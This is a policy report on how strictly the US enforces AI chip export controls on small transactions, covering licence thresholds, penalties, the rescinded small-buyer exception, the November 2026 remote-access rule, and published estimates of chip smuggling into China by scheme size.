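# How strictly governments enforce AI chip export controls on small transactions, and what would trigger tighter enforcement

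## What do the AI chip export controls forbid, and who enforces them?

Companies must get a licence from the US government before shipping the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China or any of several dozen other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues these licences. It also writes and enforces export controls, the rules that require a licence before certain goods, software or technology may go abroad or pass to certain buyers. Much of what BIS regulates is "dual-use", meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. AI chips are dual-use because the same hardware can train a chatbot or help to design a weapon.

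The US government introduced its controls on AI chips in October 2022 and has rewritten them repeatedly, most recently in November 2026. The controls still apply after a chip leaves the United States, so a later sale from Malaysia to China, or between owners inside China, can also need a licence. Refusing a licence only requires a decision in Washington, but finding out that a reseller in a third country has passed eight chips to a buyer in Shenzhen requires investigators, informants and some luck. Officials have to decide how much of that effort to spend on such a small sale.

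### Why governments care about computing power

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in a modern AI system. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which grew out of chips for video games. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones, including the H100 and its successor, the H200. A standard server holds eight of these GPUs.

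Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions or trillions of internal numbers using a vast body of text. Meta reported that training the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took about 31 million hours of computing time on H100 chips. One chip would need roughly 3,500 years to do this. Sixteen thousand chips, about the number Meta used, can do it in under three months, and the leading developers have since built much larger clusters. Running a finished model takes far less computing, and one server is enough for many models. Someone who buys eight chips therefore cannot train models on the scale that the owner of ten thousand can, unless many small purchases end up in the same place.

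The US government justifies the controls on military grounds. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) called these chips critical to developing weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, and argued that China wanted them to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The original rule, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cited "military-civil fusion", China's strategy of using civilian industry and research to strengthen its armed forces. On that view, chips sold to a private Chinese company could still be put to military use.

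The US government has not followed this reasoning consistently. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Critics said the chips would speed up China's military modernisation, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* (November 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the sales, saying they would strengthen the American technology industry, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

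### What needs a licence

A licence requirement makes an export illegal unless BIS has approved it. For AI chips, it depends first on how powerful the chip is, measured by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. It does half as many on 16-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. Since October 2023 the main control has covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as some less powerful chips with high enough performance for their area.

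Researchers often estimate stocks of computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same amount. Ten thousand H100e may mean ten thousand H100s or a smaller number of newer, faster chips. The November 2026 rule contains a limit of 12 million TPP, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, citing TechCrunch, equates to about 750 H100s, so one H100e is about 16,000 TPP.

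After the chip comes the buyer. Until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a legal briefing, covered chips needed a licence if they were going to any of about 40 countries, or if the customer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The second condition applied worldwide, so the German subsidiary of a Beijing company needed a licence in Frankfurt. A Singaporean company buying for its own data centre in Singapore did not. The main changes since the beginning are these:

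- October 2022: BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, that are going to China.
- October 2023: BIS redraws the technical limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them, and extends the controls to more countries and to Chinese-headquartered firms abroad.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement aimed at large clusters of chips.
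- May 2025: the Trump administration announces, two days before that rule was due to take effect, that it will not enforce it.
- January 2026: BIS starts to consider licences for China case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP, the H200 among them, where it had previously presumed refusal.
- November 2026: BIS formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and restricts chips for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

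The Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's advisory body on security, drafted the latest rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The law forbids selling the chips without a required licence, but it does not ban sales outright. Reuters, citing licensing data from a House committee, reports that the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Much of the illegal trade is diversion, in which a buyer gets the chips legally and then passes them to a person or country for which a licence was needed.

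The hardest line to draw has been around renting, which lets a Chinese company use chips over the internet without owning them. Reuters describes the period before November 2026 as a gap in which Chinese firms could do this from places such as Singapore. BIS now disagrees in part. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, quotes the new rule's preamble, which says the older control had always covered chips in a data centre whose main remote user was a Chinese-headquartered company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) calls such assertions "contestable", so it is still unsettled whether some past deals broke the law. BIS has invited firms that read the older control more narrowly to report themselves.

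### From the licence application to the courtroom

In a lawful deal, the seller first applies to BIS for a licence. BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State, and may approve the application, refuse it, or approve it with conditions on who may use the chips.

Much of the checking after that falls to private companies. A seller has to find out who the customer is and what the chips are for, and can still be liable if it doesn't ask. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, BIS's May 2025 guidance stressed that "knowledge" in the regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, and listed eleven warning signs for sellers. Typical signs are a customer with no history in computing, a data centre without the electricity to run what it has ordered, or a payment from a company that appears nowhere in the paperwork. Under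 the November 2026 rule, if a foreign data centre cannot or will not explain how it checks its own customers, the law also presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use.

BIS can also send officials to check whether exported goods are where the buyer declared and are being used as declared. BIS officers at American embassies and consulates do most of these end-use checks. In fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of the 1,840 checks took place after delivery, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*.

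Officials can detain a suspicious shipment before it leaves while they make inquiries, or seize it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the controls, lets BIS agents search and seize goods, carry out warrants and make arrests. Customs officers from the Department of Homeland Security, who inspect cargo at ports, can also stop goods. BIS can issue a temporary denial order, which cuts a company off from American exports for up to 180 days, without hearing from the company first. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists detained cargo, end-use checks and whistleblowers among the ways investigations begin.

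A case can then proceed as a civil matter, a criminal one, or both. BIS handles the civil side itself. It can impose a fine or take away export rights without a criminal trial, though the accused has a right to a hearing and many cases end in a settlement. Losing export rights can hurt a company more than a fine, because it also becomes illegal for anyone else to deal with the company in American-controlled goods.

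Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. Its prosecutors work with agents from BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of the Department of Homeland Security that pursues smuggling. The FBI tends to join cases in which a foreign government may be involved. Prosecutors can add charges such as conspiracy, smuggling or false statements, and a conviction for any of these also allows BIS to bar the person from exporting for up to ten years.

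The US Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. The list is useful against people whom American courts cannot reach, and BIS can add to it without a trial. Steptoe notes that BIS has warned foreign companies that it may list them for training certain AI models for Chinese parties, even if they have violated no regulation.

### The maximum penalties, and who can receive them

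Each criminal violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The court also orders the forfeiture of the goods and the proceeds. Each civil violation carries a penalty of up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The $374,474 figure dates from January 2025 and was still current in August 2026, according to *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations.

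On paper, the civil formula is harsher on small violators, relative to the value of the deal. The fixed sum applies to transactions below about $187,000, where it exceeds twice the transaction's value. Somebody who illegally exports one $30,000 chip therefore risks a fine of more than twelve times its value, compared with twice the value for somebody who exports $3 million worth.

BIS considers the maximum fine too low. David Peters, who runs its enforcement arm, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that the fines were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", and compared them with the limit of about $1.2 million per transaction under the arms export laws (Peters, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). He did not distinguish between large and small cases, but the comparison matters most for small ones, because twice the value of a large shipment is already far more than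 $1.2 million. A bill from Congressman Keith Self would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction, according to his office's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025). That would double the maximum for a large deal and more than triple it for a single chip. Legislation to raise the fines was still pending in September 2026, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

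The criminal clause in the U.S. Code's *Penalties* applies only to a person who "willfully" commits a violation. Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke, and prosecutors must prove this beyond reasonable doubt. The civil clause doesn't require willfulness, so BIS can fine a company that shipped a controlled chip to China by honest mistake, for instance because a clerk misread the classification. Lawyers call this strict liability. The company's good faith can affect only the size of the fine, since the statute allows BIS to weigh how serious the violation was, how much the company was to blame and whether it came forward.

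Strict liability doesn't apply to every rule, because some make the seller's knowledge part of the violation. Shipping an H100 to Shanghai without a licence is a violation whatever the seller believed, but shipping one to a data centre in Norway that rents too much capacity to Chinese companies breaks the November 2026 rule only if the seller knew, or had good reason to know, about those customers. Small resellers are often several steps removed from the final user, so whether there is a case will often depend on what they knew or had reason to know.

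### Three meanings of "strict"

People who call the controls strict or lax may mean the text of the rule, the chance that the government detects a violation, or the severity of the punishment. Detection and punishment together make up enforcement intensity, which can change even if the rule does not. If BIS caught one illegal sale in a hundred and imposed the full $374,474 penalty each time, the average penalty per illegal sale would be about $3,700, or an eighth of the price of a $30,000 chip. Prison is harder to include in this calculation, and probably matters more to anyone within reach of an American court.

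The rule is the easiest of the three to observe because the government publishes it. Punishments are public too, but the totals can be a poor guide to what happens to someone who sells a few servers. In fiscal year 2025, BIS imposed about $108 million in civil penalties, and $95 million of that came from one settlement with Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software.

Nobody can directly measure what share of violations officials detect, because the ones they miss go unrecorded. BIS reported 162 indictments and arrests in 2025 across all the goods it controls, up from 112 the year before. The increase could come from better detection, more smuggling, or earlier investigations coming to an end.

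## Do the rules treat a small purchase differently from a large one?

As of December 2026, hardly at all. No American rule lets a buyer of AI chips skip the licence because the order is small. The need for a licence depends on where the chips are going and who controls the buyer, and in the destinations that most worry American officials, one chip needs a licence just as ten thousand do. For a data-centre chip such as the H100, the position is this:

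| Buyer | Does one chip need a licence? | Where quantity matters |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there | Yes | A cap on total sales of each product to China, not on each order |
| A company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | Nowhere in the requirement |
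| A US-headquartered company in those five countries | No | The seller reports quantities every month |
| A company in the United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless the US government has preapproved those involved | Nowhere in the requirement |
| A company in most other countries, such as Germany, Japan or Poland | No | A data centre needs a licence for new chips if it supplies too much computing power to Chinese companies |

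BIS did once write an exemption for small buyers, but never enforced the rule that contained it.

### One chip to China

According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the original controls rested on a judgement that military and intelligence services in countries such as China could use even small quantities of advanced chips to improve their capabilities. The controls therefore set no minimum quantity. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the same applies to sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Exporters need a licence for any such sale unless one of a few exceptions applies.

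A buyer can't get around the limit by ordering many weaker chips either. In October 2023 BIS added a second test, performance density, which is roughly a chip's TPP divided by its area. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600, a tenth of an H100's, still needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. BIS wanted to stop companies from buying many smaller chips that together would match a restricted one, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

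BIS's exceptions for small exports, including those for low-value shipments, gifts and travellers' baggage, do not cover controlled AI chips going to China. eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* lists the exceptions that do, as of July 2026, and they depend on the purpose of the export. One allows replacement parts, for example, and another allows certain uses by the US government. The exception for temporary exports covers these chips only when they go abroad for inspection, testing, calibration or repair, not when business travellers take them as tools of their trade. Someone who flies to Shanghai with one H100 in a suitcase therefore needs a licence, even if they plan to bring it home.

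Graphics cards for gamers get easier treatment because of their design. Those with a total processing performance (TPP) below the main limit of 4,800 fall outside the main control. More powerful ones, such as Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 at about 5,300, can go to China under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't allow this exception for data-centre chips above the main limit. The exporter must have a written purchase order, notify BIS and then wait 25 days, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024). A commercial sample doesn't need the purchase order, but BIS clarified in April 2024 that a sample going to China still needs the notification.

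Quantity matters to some extent at this stage. BIS can respond to a notification by requiring a full licence application, and *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements* (2024) lists quantity among the factors it may consider, along with the type of chip and the buyer. In January 2025 BIS added more specific questions, such as whether the chips are for a data-centre cluster, a single workstation or use as samples. A design studio that wants three cards should therefore have an easier time than a company that wants three thousand, but both have to notify BIS.

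The other route is a licence. Since its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS has reviewed applications for the H200 and weaker chips case by case. The conditions suit large sellers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, the final buyer must run rigorous checks on anyone who might use the chips remotely, and every shipment must meet a condition before it leaves the United States. A university laboratory that wants one H200 faces much the same paperwork as a company that wants fifty thousand, so its cost of complying is far higher per chip.

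### The small-buyer exception that BIS never enforced

The Low Processing Performance exception was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which relaxed its worldwide licence requirement to different degrees for different countries. Companies from 18 allied countries and territories could buy freely if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. China and the other embargoed countries remained under the old restrictions. Every other country got a national allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s.

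Small orders could go ahead without a licence, up to a limit of 26.9 million TPP of chips per company per calendar year, provided that the company, its headquarters and its ultimate parent were all outside the embargoed group. At 15,824 TPP per H100, the limit works out to about 1,700 chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) gives the same figure. That is about 212 standard servers, far more than the few hundred chips that count as a small transaction here.

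BIS reasoned that such quantities were "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". It set its allowances for approved data-centre companies at about the size of a cluster a year behind the frontier, which it estimated at 633 million TPP (40,000 H100s) for early 2025 and 5.06 billion TPP (320,000 H100s) for 2027. The small-buyer limit was about 4% of the 2025 figure and 0.5% of the 2027 figure. A company with 1,700 H100s would need about two years to train the largest version of Llama 3.1.

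The exception's limit applied to the company that owned the chips, whichever sellers they came from. The buyer had to certify in advance that the order would not take it over the limit, and the seller had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days of the export. Sellers also had to notify BIS of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. The exception did not cover sales through distributors, which would have shut out many of the smallest buyers, since buyers of one or two servers often go to a local reseller.

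A limit per company works only if officials can tell which companies are separate. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, expected the exception to become the weakest part of the controls. A smuggler could register a shell company, with no real business, in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. Each shell company could buy 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, with no limit on the number of such companies in a country. The certificate would have offered little protection, because a shell company set up to deceive would sign it.

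Burga proposed cutting the limit to 200 H100s for buyers in countries with a higher risk of diversion, among them Malaysia, Singapore, India and the Philippines. Buyers could still have up to 1,700 if the chips had approved security features, such as location verification, which shows roughly where a chip is running. Shell companies would still have cost little compared with the chips. Someone who wanted 10,000 H100s would have needed 50 companies instead of six, which at $5,000 each is $250,000 for $250 million worth of chips. But the lower limit would have made these purchases easier to detect, because 50 new companies that each order $5 million of hardware are harder to explain than six, and BIS would have had a certificate from every one.

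Reuters reported in April 2025 that Trump administration officials were considering lowering the Diffusion Rule's limit to about 500 H100s. Two weeks later, the administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The exception remained in the regulations, but nobody was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement it applied to, so a Singaporean company could buy 1,700 chips or 17,000 without it. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule, and so could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, thought the decision's practical effect was probably limited, since the office can't force BIS to enforce anything. BIS removed the exception in November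 2026, along with most of the Diffusion Rule, which it said "has never been enforced".

In between, the administration drafted a replacement that also set requirements by the size of the installation. According to Reuters in March 2026, the draft would have required licences worldwide, but installations of up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's latest chips would have had a simpler review and possibly an exemption. Buyers of larger clusters would have faced more conditions. For installations of 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's government would have had to become involved, for example by giving security guarantees or investing in American data centres. Nvidia's latest chips were several times as powerful as an H100, so even the lowest tier covered more computing power than the Biden administration's exception. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft later that month and had published no replacement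 by early June, when Rosenbaum and Levitt were writing. The rule it issued in November has no such tiers.

### Five countries where a single chip now needs a licence

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Shipments already on their way got a 30-day grace period, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

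The licence requirement has no minimum quantity. It also covers transfers inside each country, so a reseller in Kuala Lumpur needs a licence to sell one server to another company in the city. According to the National Law Review (2026), BIS reviews applications case by case, considering the effect on American security, how well the country controls its own exports and how far it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The last two factors depend on the country, so a small buyer has no formal advantage. The first is broad enough for officials to consider the size of an order as well.

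For small buyers in these countries, the new rule is stricter than the Biden administration's would have been. Under the 2025 exception, a Thai hospital could have bought eight H100s by signing a certificate, as long as it bought directly from an exporter. Now the seller has to apply for a licence and wait. A Polish hospital is better off than under the 2025 rule, which put Poland in the middle group, because sales to Poland now need no licence.

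Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt in all five countries. An American cloud company can send thousands of chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian start-up needs a licence for a single card. The seller must report exempt sales to BIS each month, listing the buyer and its ultimate parent, the model, quantity and TPP of the chips, and the date of each transaction. These reports could give BIS a record of small sales that it would otherwise lack, but only of sales to exempt buyers.

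The United Arab Emirates has separate terms, but there too a buyer's standing with the US government matters more than the size of its order. Holland & Knight lists the country among the destinations with a new licence requirement, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. The exception is the bigger change, because exports there already needed licences in October 2023. An Emirati company without preapproval needs a licence even for one chip, while preapproved companies can trade without individual licences.

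### The 12 million TPP threshold

The November rule sets one explicit size limit, on the computing power a data centre supplies to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to those companies. That is equivalent to about 758 H100s (15,824 TPP each), or 95 standard servers, but only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s (about 36,000 TPP each).

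BIS wanted to deny Chinese companies enough computing power to train or run advanced models. The limit is strict for training, because Llama 3.1 would take more than four and a half years to train on 758 H100s, and leading models now need much more computing power. The limit is looser for running models, since a few hundred chips can serve many users. Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, doesn't count towards the limit if the company files a report with BIS.

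Under this rule, a sale of eight chips can need a licence when a sale of 5,000 does not. A supplier can sell 5,000 H100s without a licence to a Finnish data centre that has no Chinese customers. But if another Finnish data centre already rents 800 H100s to a company in Beijing, a supplier that knows this needs a licence to sell it one more eight-chip server. No licence exceptions apply unless BIS decides otherwise.

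The obligation can also arise long after the sale. A data centre that rents 700 H100s to Chinese companies and later raises this to 800 crosses the limit, so its owner or operator needs authorisation even without buying more chips. Sellers must now warn customers of this, according to the National Law Review. Data centres that were already over the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

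An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips among "linked data centers", because the rule counts them together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough. Two sites with 400 H100s each for Chinese customers are therefore over the limit if they are linked, though each is well under it otherwise.

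This clause deals with one operator that splits its capacity. It does less about a Chinese company that rents modest amounts from several unconnected operators, which resembles the problem Burga saw in the earlier exception. BIS can respond by telling a particular seller that a shipment carries an unacceptable risk and so needs a licence, but it first has to find out about the arrangement.

It is also unclear whether a data centre should add together the computing power it supplies to several Chinese customers. The National Law Review describes the limit as computing power supplied to "a company", while Holland & Knight refers to "entities". If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s, the data centre is over the limit if they are counted together and far below it if they are counted separately. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies address the threshold and the counting method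 in their comments on the rule, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

A data centre below 12 million TPP may still need a licence. BIS now reads the older control, which has no minimum, as covering data centres whose main remote user is Chinese. On that reading, a site with only 16 chips could need a licence if a Chinese customer used more than half of its computing power. BIS previously held that providing computing power over the internet fell outside its regulations (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026), so small operators may not have expected this.

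### When a shipment must be declared

Officials can act on a small sale only if they know about it, and customs declarations are one way they find out. Exporters normally have to file shipment details electronically before the goods leave the United States, including what the goods are, their value and who will receive them. The Census Bureau's Foreign Trade Regulations usually exempt any type of goods whose total value in the shipment is $2,500 or less.

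That floor does not apply to exports that need a licence. BIS's regulations also remove it for almost anything on the Commerce Control List, which covers goods with specific export controls, that is going to China, Russia or Venezuela, even if no licence is needed. An exporter who sends one $1,800 gaming card to China under the notification exception therefore has to declare it.

The $2,500 limit makes little difference for data-centre chips. An H100 costs about $25,000, ten times the limit, so an exporter must declare even a single chip going to Germany, for which no licence is needed. A dishonest exporter can still describe the chip as something else, and an inspector is less likely to notice one mislabelled box than a pallet of servers.

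The larger gap is that these declarations cover only goods leaving the United States. When a reseller in Singapore sends two servers to China, American law requires a licence, but the reseller files nothing with American customs, so BIS has to learn of the sale some other way.

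## How much do small purchases add up to?

Researchers estimate that several hundred thousand restricted AI chips had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. In the cases that have become public, two very large schemes account for about 90% of the computing power, and schemes that handled fewer than a thousand chips account for less than 0.1%. Small purchases probably make up a larger share than that, because large schemes are easier to find and some large schemes consist of many modest shipments. Nobody has been able to measure the share directly.

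### Two ways to smuggle chips

Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, thought that only hundreds of restricted chips would reach China that year. They also forecast how many could arrive in 2025 if people linked to the Chinese state tried to smuggle on a large scale and nobody introduced new measures to stop them.

Grunewald and Aird compared two smuggling patterns. In one, smugglers set up shell companies in about ten countries, mostly in Asia, and each company places small orders with Nvidia's distributors while posing as a business such as a start-up or an insurer. Nvidia listed 21 distributors in those countries, and Grunewald and Aird expected that number to grow by a factor of 1.7. They guessed that 60% of distributors would sell to shell companies at any given time, and that each of these would have about three such customers, buying 100 chips a year apiece.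 Multiplying these guesses gives about 6,400 chips a year. Their simulation, which let each guess vary widely, gave a lower central estimate of 1,500, with a 95% interval from 10 to 190,000.

In the other pattern, smugglers run a few real cloud companies that buy in bulk from Nvidia or server makers, keep some chips to serve genuine customers and send the rest to China. Two such companies, each buying 8,000 chips a year and diverting 80% of them, would send about 13,000 chips to China each year. Grunewald and Aird estimated 14,000, with an interval from 900 to 210,000.

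Grunewald and Aird doubted that BIS could do much about the small orders, since it lacked the staff to pursue many minor violations and shell companies are easy to replace. But they estimated that placing small orders through shell companies would add about 25% to the cost of each chip, compared with about 3% for cloud companies, which could spread their expenses over thousands of chips. Their forecast for 2025 was 5,500 chips, with an interval from 150 to 200,000, allowing for both methods and for difficulties they might have missed.

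### How the estimates grew

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though they thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In late 2023 they had given even odds that a determined effort would bring in more than 12,500 that year.

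They kept the two patterns but now favored the one based on small orders. They gave a 75% chance that small orders were the only major smuggling route in 2024, a 20% chance that cloud companies were also smuggling on a large scale, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

Grunewald and Fist estimated the small orders by counting sellers in China rather than distributors abroad. The Wall Street Journal found about 70 sellers openly advertising restricted chips, and their own search of Chinese websites turned up a similar number. They assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The midpoints of those ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month each, which gives about 118,000 chips a year.

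This does not establish that small purchases make up most of the trade. The data show how many chips a seller in Shenzhen might sell, while "small orders" describes how smugglers are thought to have bought them abroad. A seller who moves 130 chips a month could have bought a year's supply through 15 shell companies or from one large diverted shipment.

The most detailed estimate so far is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power. It estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total computing power. It doesn't include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

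Epoch AI estimated this figure both from the number of chips diverted from lawful supply chains and from the number sold in China. Every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two estimates should roughly match.

On the supply side, Epoch AI added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public, which came to about 282,000 H100e. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases. This gave an estimate of 530,000 H100e, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

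At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by their likely sales, much as Grunewald and Fist had done, and added about a fifth for chips that Chinese companies import without a middleman. This gave 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averaged this result with its estimate from the supply end, giving more weight to the supply end, where some of the quantities come from indictments.

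The largest uncertainty on the supply side is the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light. If 150,000 H100e from the alleged cases really reached China, total smuggling would be just under 190,000 H100e at an 80% detection rate and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI used a central value of 25% and a likely range of 10% to 80% in its main text, though a footnote puts the upper end at 60%. It drew partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), since no one has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI argued that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler also reveals earlier shipments. That reasoning fits a company that has been diverting servers for a year better than someone who carries a few chips through an airport once.

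Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 alone was about 280,000 chips, roughly 50 times Grunewald and Aird's forecast and above the top of their 95% interval. Part of the difference is that smuggling surged in 2025 while the United States blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China. Grunewald and Aird had also expected a typical front company to buy about 8,000 chips a year, whereas the largest alleged scheme involved about 80,000.

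Other estimates vary even more:

- Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. He started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, so his estimate isn't independent of theirs.
- Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $250,000 for an eight-chip server, the gap would be worth about 100,000 chips. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but this method doesn't depend on a guess about detection.
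- SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in November 2026 that restricted Nvidia hardware with a power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to between 1.5 million B200s and 2.1 million H200s. Either would be more than 2 million H100e, above the top of Epoch AI's range, though SemiAnalysis covers a longer period.
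- Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". It told Tom's Hardware, for *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, that diversion amounted to less than half a percent in recent court cases. Epoch AI's central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but it includes undetected smuggling, which court cases leave out.

None of these totals is broken down by the size of the purchase.

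### The known cases, by size

Epoch AI's list of alleged cases does give sizes. Grouped by the number of chips in each scheme, it looks like this:

| Size of scheme | Cases | Chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 chips | 2 | 130,000 | 252,000 | 89% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 chips | 7 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 10% |
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | 3 | 466 | 147 | 0.05% |

The two largest cases are Supermicro and Megaspeed. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a California server maker, of selling about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed many of them on to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's auditors at first could not find about 50,000 of them. The three smallest cases involve 400 older A100 chips, 60 chips held by a Shenzhen merchant and six carried by a student.

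Both large figures are open to challenge. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. In the Supermicro case, the indictment states specifically that servers worth $510 million reached China, a fifth of the total sold to the Southeast Asian company. On the most cautious reading, which leaves out Megaspeed and counts only the $510 million for Supermicro, the total falls to about 57,000 H100e, and schemes with fewer than 1,000 chips still make up only 0.3% of it.

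Newer allegations would add to the large end. The Information, a technology news site, reported that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Grunewald notes that some of those chips may be the same ones Megaspeed bought.

The list is a biased sample, though, because large schemes leave more traces. One broker's $120 million order was so big that Nvidia had to inspect the site where the buyer claimed to be installing the chips. The student's six chips became known because he told a reporter. Officials and journalists have probably missed far more small schemes than large ones.

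Schemes with fewer than 1,000 chips would match the computing power of the two largest only if there were about 1,700 times as many of them as are on the list, or some 5,000. Travellers carrying six H100s each would need to make 42,000 trips to match it. Undetected small schemes could plausibly amount to a hundred times the known ones, but that would still be only about 15,000 H100 equivalents.

### Large schemes made of small shipments

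Epoch AI counts schemes, and a scheme can include hundreds of purchases. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a computer supplier, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China. Outlook India reports that one shipment in the indictment was 27 servers worth about $7.6 million. At eight chips per server, that is 216 chips, which this report counts as a small transaction.

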